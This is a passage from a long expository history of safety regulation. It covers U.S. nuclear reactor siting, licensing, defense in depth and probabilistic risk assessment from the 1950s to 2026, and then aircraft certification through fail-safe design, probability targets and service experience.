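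The dose limits were also partly a matter of choice. Radiation experts already used 25 rem as a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, but they had no agreed equivalent for the thyroid. A scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that existing standards implied 150 rem. The AEC kept its thyroid limit at 300 rem, a figure Mazuzan and Walker call completely arbitrary. The agency said that both limits were reference values for judging sites, not acceptable doses for the public in an emergency.

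The advisory committee had opposed putting such numbers into a regulation. It argued in 1960 that no experiment could prove them and that they would give the public an unwarranted impression of certainty. It wanted the staff to publish the method in technical journals, as the opinion of informed individuals. Clifford Beck, who led the staff's work, replied that even arbitrary numbers were better than the undefined procedures then in use. The two sides compromised by calling Part 100 a guide. After industry objected too, they moved the worked example into the separate document.

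The pessimistic assumptions served much the same purpose as a boiler's safety factor, but the method still depended on the containment holding. If the building failed at the start, all the airborne iodine could escape. This was a quarter of the iodine in the core, and 12,000 times the amount the method assumed would escape in the first two hours. Good weather might offset some of the difference, but nobody could count on it.

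The required distance to the nearest town was meant to give some protection against accidents worse than the assumed one. The Atomic Energy Commission explained in *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) that such accidents were conceivable, and that it might not be possible to protect the people of a large town in time. It had added the requirement after finding that, for several projects, such a distance roughly met its aims. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, wanted to delete the requirement because its multiplier of one and a third had no technical basis.

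Oak Ridge had a different complaint about an earlier version of the rule, which said that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), the laboratory objected that the agency had defined neither the accident nor the number. Parillo (2019) points out in *Petition for Rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* that the AEC kept the distance in the final rule but left out the objective of limiting deaths.

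The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also changed how it dealt with novel reactors. Its draft from early 1961 said that unproven designs would need "more isolated sites", and that the isolation should increase with the uncertainty about whether they would behave safely. Industry groups wanted more credit for engineered safeguards. The AEC staff copied whole sections of the Atomic Industrial Forum's redraft into the final rule, which accepted such safeguards for novel reactors as an alternative to isolation. Distance protects people even if a new design fails in a way nobody expected, whereas a safety system built for that design may be just as unproven as the reactor.

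### Construction before proof of safety

A utility has to choose a site and commit money long before its engineers finish the design. The AEC first dealt with this problem with a reactor at North Carolina State. The college had to resolve the most important safety questions before construction began. The AEC then agreed to supply enriched uranium, but held it back until the college had answered the remaining questions and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. Power reactors later went through similar steps, first a construction permit, then an operating license.

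The Power Reactor Development Company, headed by the president of Detroit Edison, presented a much harder case for this arrangement. It wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. A fast breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium fuel at least as fast as it uses fuel up. The coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if exposed to air or water. In June 1955 the advisory committee warned that experiments had not confirmed the company's safety assumptions, and that it could not recommend operating the reactor so close to a populated area until they did.

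The AEC had little experience with breeder reactors. Its small experimental breeder in Idaho had shown that the chain reaction could, under certain conditions, strengthen as the core heated up, the opposite of what designers want. A power surge damaged that reactor's core in November 1955. A larger experimental breeder was due to start in 1959, too late to serve as a prototype. The Commission nevertheless approved construction in the summer of 1956.

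Labor unions challenged the permit, arguing that the Commission had to establish the reactor's safety before anyone built it. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed, seven to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The Court held that the Commission could allow construction if it had reasonable assurance that the plant could operate safely at that site, and leave a definitive safety finding until it considered an operating license. The company was building at its own risk and might lose everything it spent. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favor the applicant over the public.

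Two-step licensing suits reactors because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. Research can continue during construction without exposing anyone to radiation, and the agency controls when the danger begins. The public benefits only if the agency is willing to refuse a license for a finished plant, and Douglas worried that it would not be.

### Credibility as a judgment of probability

"Credible" was hard to define because it stood for an unwritten judgment of probability. A research group at the University of Michigan Law School, commenting on the 1961 proposal, doubted that anyone could identify a maximum believable accident as precisely as the AEC seemed to expect. It suggested that applicants list every credible type of accident, because smaller and likelier ones might matter more, at least for test reactors. Oak Ridge similarly noted that the proposal did not say how far waste and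 spent-fuel facilities outside the containment had to be from the site boundary, although accidents there would be much more probable than a core melt and could still expose neighbors to radiation.

Reviewers also drew an odd line between credible and incredible accidents. They treated melting of the fuel as credible, although it required both the complete break of a main pipe, which DiNunno and colleagues call "extremely unlikely", and emergency cooling that failed or fell short. But the reviewers assumed that the containment would survive such an accident, and that assumption came into dispute in 1966 as reactors grew larger.

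To support the method, the staff compared the distances it produced with those at 15 reactors that companies had proposed or the AEC had authorized. Dresden's calculated exclusion radius was half a mile, the same as its actual one. Ten of the 15 met both the calculated exclusion radius and the calculated distance to a town. Indian Point's exclusion radius was 0.3 miles, less than the calculated 0.48, but the AEC accepted it because of the double containment.

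This agreement is little evidence of safety, because the staff had designed the method to give distances in line with existing practice. The boiler code's margin also came from practice, but thousands of explosions had tested that practice. No licensed American power reactor had yet suffered the accident that these distances were meant for.

Beck expected applicants to try to "beat the system" by showing that the real numbers for their reactors were more favorable, and he thought the effort would produce useful research. They had plenty of room to try, because DiNunno and colleagues gave no credit for sprays and filters, which they thought could cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. The iodine dose is proportional to both the reactor's power and the fraction of iodine that escapes. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with a filter that removes 90 percent of the iodine therefore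 has the same iodine distances as a 100-megawatt reactor without one, and the nearest town can be 2.9 miles away instead of 13.7. A filter that removes 99 percent reduces the distance to 0.7 miles.

By the late 1970s some people at the NRC worried that safety systems could make almost any site acceptable on paper. Parillo, an NRC engineer who filed his petition as a private individual, recounts that a task force recommended replacing dose calculations with fixed minimum distances, which would have protected people even when the calculations were wrong. After many objections to a proposed rule, the NRC kept the calculations in 1996 and replaced the two dose limits with a single limit of 25 rem, which combines the doses to the whole body and to individual organs. Parillo argues that this allows the thyroid dose to go well above 300 rem, so new reactors face a weaker limit than the earliest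 ones did.

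## Defense in depth in reactor licensing, and what risk estimates later showed

Distance was the outermost of several protections between a power reactor and the public. Sealed metal tubes, called cladding, hold the fuel and most of its fission products. The tubes stand in a thick steel vessel, and pipes carry cooling water through it. If a pipe breaks, an emergency core cooling system pumps in more water to keep the fuel from melting. The containment building encloses all of this, and Part 100 kept the land beyond it thinly populated.

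Engineers call this arrangement of successive and preferably independent protections defense in depth. Its purpose is to keep any single failure from causing the harm. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used the term consistently. Some of the statements the NRC has collected count the layers by purpose: preventing accidents, correcting those that start, and limiting the harm from those that are not brought under control. Reviewers judged the layers against design basis accidents, which a plant must withstand without endangering the public. These accidents succeeded the maximum credible accident as the standard for review.

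Without knowing how likely each layer is to fail, a regulator cannot say how many layers are enough.

### One failure at a time

Within each layer, the AEC applied the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one of its components fails. Using the system's diagram, a reviewer assumes that one pump has failed and checks that the remaining equipment can still do the job, then repeats the check for each valve and generator. The reviewer doesn't need to know how often components fail. Designers usually meet the criterion by installing two or more parallel sets of equipment, called trains.

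Suppose that a cooling train fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If two trains fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures have a cause that disables every train at once, such as a mistake that the same crew makes on all the pumps. The chance of losing both trains is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

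or about one in 925. The first term is the shared cause and the second is two separate failures that happen to coincide. Adding more trains of the same kind barely helps:

| Identical trains | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
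| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the second train different from the first helps more. If a different type of pump and a separate maintenance crew cut the portion of failures shared by both trains from a tenth to a hundredth, the two trains fail together about once in 5,000 times.

When one event or defect disables several supposedly independent protections, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A reviewer who considers the failure of only one component at a time will not find it. At a West German reactor, a shared defect disabled the relays that were supposed to shut the reactor down. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around the control cables. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables. Bartel reports that 628 of them were important to safety,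 and that operators had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

The criterion also has gaps. The 2026 Code of Federal Regulations still lists, among matters not yet suitably defined, whether safety systems that carry fluids should withstand the failure of a passive component, one with no moving part to start or switch.

### The China syndrome

The siting method of 1962 assumed that a core could melt and the containment would still hold. In 1966, experts reviewing large new reactors at Dresden and Indian Point recognized that these two assumptions conflicted, because a molten core that large might have enough energy to melt through its vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. A failure of emergency cooling could therefore cause the containment to fail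 too, so the two layers were not independent.

Some members of the AEC's advisory committee wanted stronger containments and safety systems that differed from one another. General Electric wanted emergency cooling to have enough backups that containment designers could assume it would prevent major core damage. According to Wellock, one of its executives complained of an "almost mystical belief" in containment. The company also argued, correctly as it turned out, that design basis accidents ignored small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that the company did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective".

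The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements, but it gave General Electric much of what else it wanted. An AEC task force endorsed making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and the agency shifted research from the behavior of molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recognized that engineers who had previously claimed containment would keep the radioactivity in even after the worst accident now had to claim that such an accident was extremely improbable. They had no reliable way to calculate that probability.

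The AEC's general design criteria, its list of basic requirements for every plant, grew at the same time. The 1965 draft had about two dozen criteria, one of which required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft had 70 and required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure. With less certainty that the containment would hold, the AEC demanded more of the equipment that protects it, extending the single-failure criterion from shutdown systems to electric power and to the systems that cool the core and containment.

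The AEC adopted the final version of the criteria in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. They were minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved for construction, and guidance for other reactors. An analysis for the NRC later concluded that only slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other reactor types, and that the NRC should modify or replace the rest.

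### Why early failure estimates came out too low

Brookhaven's unpublished update of WASH-740 raised the worst-case toll to perhaps 45,000 deaths, but estimates of its probability differed widely. Bartel writes that the AEC came to blame much of the error in these estimates on common-cause failures, which the estimators could not quantify.

The dispute over reactor shutdown systems shows how such failures distort a calculation. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, pointed out that every plant had an upset requiring rapid shutdown about once a year. He estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failure a year. General Electric's odds of one in 400 trillion implied one failure about every 400 billion years for the same 1,000 reactors.

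Multiplying small probabilities easily produces such long odds. Eight independent components that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in 10¹⁶. But General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion could be right only if every cause that could disable all the backups at once, including a bad batch of relays, was even rarer. Nobody had evidence for that, and West Germany had already had such a defect. Wellock reports that other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability of failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC's technical adviser, called the company's estimate "nonsense".

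### How WASH-1400 reached its estimate

By 1972 the AEC needed better numbers for political reasons. It had refused antinuclear groups' requests for the unpublished update, but then a senator asked for it too. The Environmental Protection Agency also wanted more than the AEC's own judgment that the worst accidents were too improbable to consider in environmental reviews. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study with Saul Levine of its own staff. Nearly 60 experts worked on WASH-1400, at a cost of about $3 million. They examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and combined two kinds of diagram:

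1. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimated how often each occurs.
2. For each event they drew an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence.
3. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to the component failures and human errors that could produce it. Where the system fails only if several parts fail, they multiplied the probabilities, with a correction for shared causes. Where any one part is enough, they roughly added them.
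4. They multiplied the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each failure along the path, then added up all the sequences that end in a melted core.
5. They estimated how much radioactive material each type of accident would release, where the weather would carry it and how many people it would harm.

Suppose a leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and the two cooling trains in the earlier example must respond. If a tenth of their failures are shared, both trains fail and the core melts about once in 925,000 reactor-years. An analyst who wrongly treats the trains as independent would estimate once in 10 million reactor-years.

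Rasmussen won the commissioners' support in May 1973 with a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. He had done little fault-tree work by then and based the figure on the chance that a reactor vessel would burst. The draft study of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final version in 1975 put it at about one in 20,000. At the final rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core melt about every 200 years.

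These figures were uncertain. Estimates of a component's failure rate often had an error band of a factor of three or ten in either direction. But even if the draft figure was ten times too high, the true rate would be one in 170,000, almost six times the one in a million that experts had long assumed. The study also found that most accidents would do less harm than people had thought.

The ranking of accidents by their contribution to risk was more useful than the estimate of total risk. The sudden break of a large pipe, around which the AEC had built its siting and cooling rules, contributed little to the risk of a core melt. Small leaks, ordinary upsets, human error, common-cause failures and station blackout (the loss of both outside power and the plant's own emergency generators) contributed more. The NRC did not issue a rule on station blackout until 1988.

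### The partial rejection of 1979

In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their September 1978 report, they endorsed the method and said it had made reactor safety more rational. They also found that the study handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, assumed evacuations would go unrealistically well and covered only plants running at full power. It examined just two reactors and understated its uncertainty.

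The reviewers were harshest about the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and meteor strikes as though the figures were equally reliable. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock, they objected to its "soothing tones" and called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned its staff not to use the absolute risk figures uncritically. It did not reject the whole study, though newspapers reported roughly that it had.

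### What Three Mile Island confirmed

On March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but the backup pumps supplied no water because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. The control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. Cooling water was escaping through the open valve, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

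This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked above the large pipe break. But Bartel points out that the study's analysis of Surry had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turn off pumps they need. The two plants also had different steam generators, so their accident sequences cannot be compared directly. The study did correctly predict that the containment would hold in most cases of severe core damage.

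One accident provides much less evidence about the frequency of core melts. By the early 2000s, American power reactors had run for roughly 2,500 reactor-years, with one core melt. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 12 percent. At the previously assumed rate of one in a million, it is 0.25 percent, so Three Mile Island is strong evidence against that assumption. But at one in 2,000, ten times the study's rate, the chance is about 71 percent. The accident therefore does not rule out a rate much higher than the one Rasmussen's team calculated.

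Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and the NRC and the industry took it up again. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that used over 15 years of additional research and operating data. Its risk estimates were similar to those in WASH-1400 but somewhat lower.

### Unranked layers and missing accidents

Critics of the early approach argue that regulators kept adding safety equipment without knowing which additions mattered. Behr (2021), in *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, quotes one regulator describing "one safety system on the back of another". At one reactor, regulators had required 64 upgrades by 1976. Levine used WASH-1400 to check the rules then in force and found some too strict and others too weak.

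This lack of ranking affected safety as well as cost. Engineers had spent years preparing for the large pipe break but had given little attention to the combination of a stuck valve and a misleading panel. Similar valves had stuck at other plants, but nobody had alerted the operators at Three Mile Island.

Defenders of defense in depth reply that the layers protect against accidents missing from every model, and Three Mile Island also supports their view. The operators overrode the emergency cooling, the system that General Electric had wanted to make the main defense in 1966. More backup pumps might not have helped, because the same mistaken belief could have led the operators to turn them all down. The containment did not depend on what the operators believed, and it kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. But the molten fuel never left the reactor vessel, so the accident did not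 show whether the containment could survive the China syndrome.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan is a harder case for both sides. After a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in March 2011, the emergency generators started and kept the cores cool until a tsunami flooded the site and disabled the emergency power and other vital systems. Three cores melted, and the containments leaked radioactive material. Backup generators satisfy the single-failure criterion even when one flood can disable them all.

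A risk assessment could have missed the danger as well. WASH-1400's main calculations covered only failures inside the plant. To add floods, an analyst has to estimate how often a very large tsunami strikes a given stretch of coast, and if that estimate is far too low, floods add almost nothing to the calculated risk. Even without the estimate, a fault tree can show that water above a certain height disables every generator, so a designer can move one uphill.

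The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how a calculated risk can mislead a regulator. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles on top of reactor vessels, and the plant's owner used its risk assessment to argue that it could safely delay an inspection. The NRC agreed, accepting an increase of about one in 200,000 in the chance of core damage. In 2002, workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel. Only a liner three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The NRC later calculated that the chance of core damage while the hole existed was about six in 1,000, over a thousand times higher. The first figure was wrong mainly because nobody knew about the hole. Emergency cooling and containment would still have been available if the liner had burst.

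Together, these cases support using risk assessments to rank known accidents and keeping different kinds of protection for accidents that analysts have missed. They give less support for adding copies of the same equipment, or for removing a layer of protection because a model shows it is unnecessary.

### Fixed criteria and risk assessment in 2026

The NRC adopted much the same compromise. Its 1995 policy called for more use of PRA, but to complement the fixed rules and support defense in depth. The older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, still work this way. Criterion 17 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's own power supplies to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure", whatever risk the plant's PRA estimates.

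In March 2026 the NRC finalized a third route, Part 53, which is optional and covers reactors of any type. It took effect on April 29. Campbell (2026) writes in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA is largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it influences which equipment counts as safety-related and how a company plans for emergencies. An applicant must identify possible accidents, from expected upsets to very unlikely sequences, including combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards. *Analysis requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026) allows the applicant to analyze them with a PRA, other systematic methods, or both. That choice helps developers of new designs, who may lack the operating data for a full PRA.

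Part 53 keeps several fixed requirements. The applicant must still analyze at least one design basis accident, and show that the plant can stop the chain reaction and cool its fuel over the long term after any accident it analyzes. *Defense in depth* (2026), the rule's section on layers of protection, calls for enough protection to compensate for uncertainty about models, barriers, equipment and staff. For accidents other than design basis accidents, the applicant may not rely on a single design feature or human action, "no matter how robust".

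The Breakthrough Institute, a group that supports nuclear power, objects in its analysis *Part 53* that this limit can add complexity to inherently safe designs without materially reducing risk. That may be true of a design whose behavior engineers already understand well, but whether a new reactor is inherently safe is itself uncertain. NRC chairman Christopher Hanson said in 2021, while the agency was still writing the rule, that "where data is missing, there must be defense in depth".

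The rule also sets no number for acceptable risk. Applicants propose their own measures and targets, which the NRC must find acceptable. The Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to use established benchmarks. Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, for example, living near a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a person's risk of accidental death or fatal cancer.

The NRC's proposed Part 57 returns to an older method for very small reactors. A design would qualify if a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 1 rem in an accident. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that applicants could show this using either a maximum credible accident or a more pessimistic "maximum hypothetical" one. The rule would also limit the reactor to ten metric tons of nuclear fuel material. The NRC describes this cap as an extra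 measure of defense in depth, and an inspector can check it by weight.

A 2025 executive order required the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed 17 sets of changes in 553 pages. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the changes would offer risk-informed alternatives to long-standing fixed requirements and revise the siting criteria in Part 100. The chairman, Ho Nieh, wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and hopes to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of the year. In October 2026 the NRC also finalized a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from military and Department of Energy reactors.

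These changes give the NRC's reviewers more to judge while the agency is losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. A junior engineer can check from a diagram whether a system survives the loss of one pump, but it takes much more experience to decide whether a company has chosen the right measure of risk and analyzed every important accident.

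## Aircraft certification by fail-safe design, testing and service experience

Aircraft regulators, unlike reactor regulators, had a steady supply of accidents to study. The sociologist John Downer, in *Book Review*, counts 51 fatal commercial airplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 began federal regulation of aviation in the United States. It let the Secretary of Commerce require full details of an aircraft's design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods of construction. A manufacturer sent drawings and a stress analysis to the department's Aeronautics Branch, whose engineers checked the figures. The manufacturer also had to show by test that parts could bear their loads, and a government inspector flew the finished airplane. The Branch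 then issued a type certificate, which approved the design and so covered every aircraft built to it. It issued the first in March 1927, for a small biplane called the Buhl Airster. Regulators later added separate approvals for the factory and for each aircraft that left it.

The Civil Air Regulations, which replaced the early rules in the late 1930s, prescribed much of an airplane's design in detail, including what gusts and maneuvers engineers had to assume, how well the airplane had to climb after an engine failed, and which instruments it had to carry. As with boilers, inspectors could check all of this without a risk estimate.

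### The 1.5 load factor

The main structural rule is based on the limit load, the largest load engineers expect an airplane to meet in service. The structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times this load for at least three seconds without breaking. An airliner designed for maneuvers at 2.5 times the force of gravity must therefore hold together at 3.75 times.

The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 is far smaller than the boiler code's because an airplane built like a boiler would be too heavy to fly. One common explanation for the figure is that it was roughly the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in the aluminum alloys of the 1930s. Because the margin was so thin, designers needed good information about loads, and government researchers put recorders on airliners to measure how hard gusts struck them. Pilots also had to stay within certified limits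 on speed and weight.

### The Comet and fatigue

The British de Havilland Comet, which in 1952 became the first jet airliner in service, had passed its strength tests comfortably. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, and in April another did near Naples, killing 56 people in total. One aircraft had made about 1,290 pressurized flights and the other about 900.

Investigators put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had made in service. The cause was metal fatigue: each flight stretched the skin and let it relax, so cracks grew from the corners of windows and other openings at stresses that new metal could easily bear. Like the boiler formula, the 1.5 factor doesn't account for repeated loading.

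De Havilland had tested for fatigue too. A section of cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, some 20 times as many as the second aircraft lost had gone through. But the company had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its working pressure, which stretched the metal at the corners and left it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the Comets that passengers flew. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) uses the Comet as a case where a test differed from real service in a way that mattered.

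In 1956 American regulators let manufacturers either show that a structure would last without dangerous fatigue or use fail-safe design, in which the aircraft can still fly and land safely after a part fails. In a fail-safe wing, several members share the load, so if one cracks through, the others hold. The designer doesn't have to know when the first crack will start, but someone has to find it before the other members fail.

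A weakness of fail-safe design became clear in 1977, when part of the tail of a Boeing 707 freighter broke off near Lusaka, Zambia, killing six people. A fatigue crack had severed one structural member, and its backup did not hold. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted damage-tolerance rules. Manufacturers had to assume that cracks would occur, calculate how fast they would grow, and schedule inspections to find them before they became dangerous. If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, an inspection every 4,000 flights gives three chances to find it.

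In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a single crack to stop at a reinforcing strap and open a flap that would safely release the pressure. Instead, many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) argues from this case that some accidents are unavoidable. Investigators could still learn from it, and regulators later required manufacturers to limit how long an airframe may fly before such cracking becomes a danger.

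### The single-fault rule

Regulators applied the same reasoning to hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls. Under the fail-safe concept in the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers must assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. They do this with backups, physical separation, crew warnings and ways to limit the damage. The FAA expects them to combine at least two such techniques in most cases.

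The rule resembles the single-failure criterion for reactors, but the FAA defines a single failure more broadly, to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If one burst pipe could disable both hydraulic systems, the reviewer treats the loss of both as one failure. The applicant therefore has to look for common causes of failure before it can count a backup as protection.

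The single-fault rule was easiest to apply when each system did one job and interacted little with the others. Later airplanes had more functions whose loss would be catastrophic and more systems that interacted. A reviewer could confirm that an airplane would survive any one failure without knowing whether two backups were enough or how likely a combination of failures was. To judge such combinations, the FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982. In 1998 an advisory group warned that even these methods might not cover highly integrated electronics and software. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the agency also accepts evidence of how rigorously the manufacturer developed and checked them.

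### Deriving one in a billion

The FAA's limits on probability become stricter as the consequences get worse.

| Consequence of the failure | Permitted frequency | Probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
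| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

British regulators derived the last figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s and 1970s:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the design of aircraft systems, so in a new airplane all system failures together should cause fewer than one in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
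3. Adding up every hazard on an airplane was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The regulators therefore arrived at one in a billion by dividing a total among failure conditions, and nobody had observed a rate that low. The number of conditions they assumed was arbitrary. An airplane with 1,000 of them could meet the target for each and still have a combined rate of 10⁻⁶, equal to the entire severe accident rate the regulators started from.

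The effect on a fleet depends on the same assumption. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of a failure not anticipated in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents.

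The FAA says that these figures are not accident-rate goals. A favorable calculation also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and the agency normally doesn't accept a single failure that would be catastrophic, however improbable it is. For some hazards, the agency doesn't require a probability. It considers crew error rates infeasible to calculate, so specialists judge whether a crew would notice a warning and respond in time. For emergency exits and lighting, it requires particular design features or reliability tests, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability.

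### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

An average probability can hide a weak design. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the airplane after landing. The contamination and a later short circuit together opened the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule, uses the accident to illustrate a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it occurs.

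Suppose a backup has failed unnoticed on a tenth of all flights, and the failure it guards against happens once in 100 million hours. The average risk is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target, even though on a tenth of flights a single further failure would cause a disaster.

The final rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to minimize how long they last. It sets extra limits where one latent failure and one further failure would be catastrophic. The probability that the latent failure is present must be at most one in 1,000, so the design in the example would now be rejected. Once the latent failure is present, the probability of the second failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design at both limits would have a risk of 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the older target still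 applies.

The FAA first proposed the one-in-1,000 limit for every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. The avionics maker Garmin and several foreign regulators objected, and the agency moved that broader limit into guidance. The rule also makes standards more consistent across the airplane's systems. Manufacturers must now account for how a system failure affects the structure. If the device that limits rudder movement at high speed fails, for example, a sharp turn of the rudder could overload the tail. Maintenance checks that the safety assessment relies on become mandatory.

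Lessons from accident investigations can take decades to become rules. The final rule came 33 years after the Lauda crash and also addresses a 1999 National Transportation Safety Board recommendation for reliable backups in rudder controls. Regulators can order repairs to airplanes already in service much sooner.

### Downer's explanation of airline safety

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that establishing such extreme reliability in advance should be impossible, because tests and models have inherent limits that can hide errors from even a rigorous assessment. Under the formula for rare accidents given earlier, if a part ran for a billion hours (more than 114,000 years) without failing, we would have only 63 percent confidence that its failure rate was below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

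Engineers get around this by testing components separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. If two independent channels each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is about one in a billion. Each channel needs about 95,000 failure-free test hours to support its figure with 95 percent confidence, which 11 units can complete in a year. But if just 1 percent of a channel's failures also disable the other, the pair fails about 300 times as often as the multiplication predicts.

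Tests may also differ from service conditions. The FAA has birds fired into an engine from a cannon to check whether it can survive swallowing them. Testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but Downer reports long disputes over which birds to use, how many and at what speed. One flock can also stop several engines, even if a calculation treats their failures as independent. Downer accepts that such doubts are tolerable in most engineering, but they undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because even a tiny error in the model could be larger than the calculated risk.

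Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators mostly infer a new airplane's reliability from the record of earlier ones. He identifies three practices that make this possible:

- Manufacturers change designs slowly. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use.
- Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, which exposes rare combinations of conditions that no test included.
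- Investigators study accidents in great detail, sometimes spending years searching the ocean floor, and manufacturers correct the design. Boeing collects the lessons in a volume that its designers consult when they plan a new airplane.

The practices depend on one another. If designers change too much at once, old service records are less useful for judging the new airplane, and a lesson about one arrangement of rivets may no longer apply.

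The Boeing 787's battery failures support this account. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight-hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within days of each other, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been at most about one in 20,000. Large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, so there was little service record to correct the calculation. Nobody died, partly because one airplane was parked and the other landed quickly.

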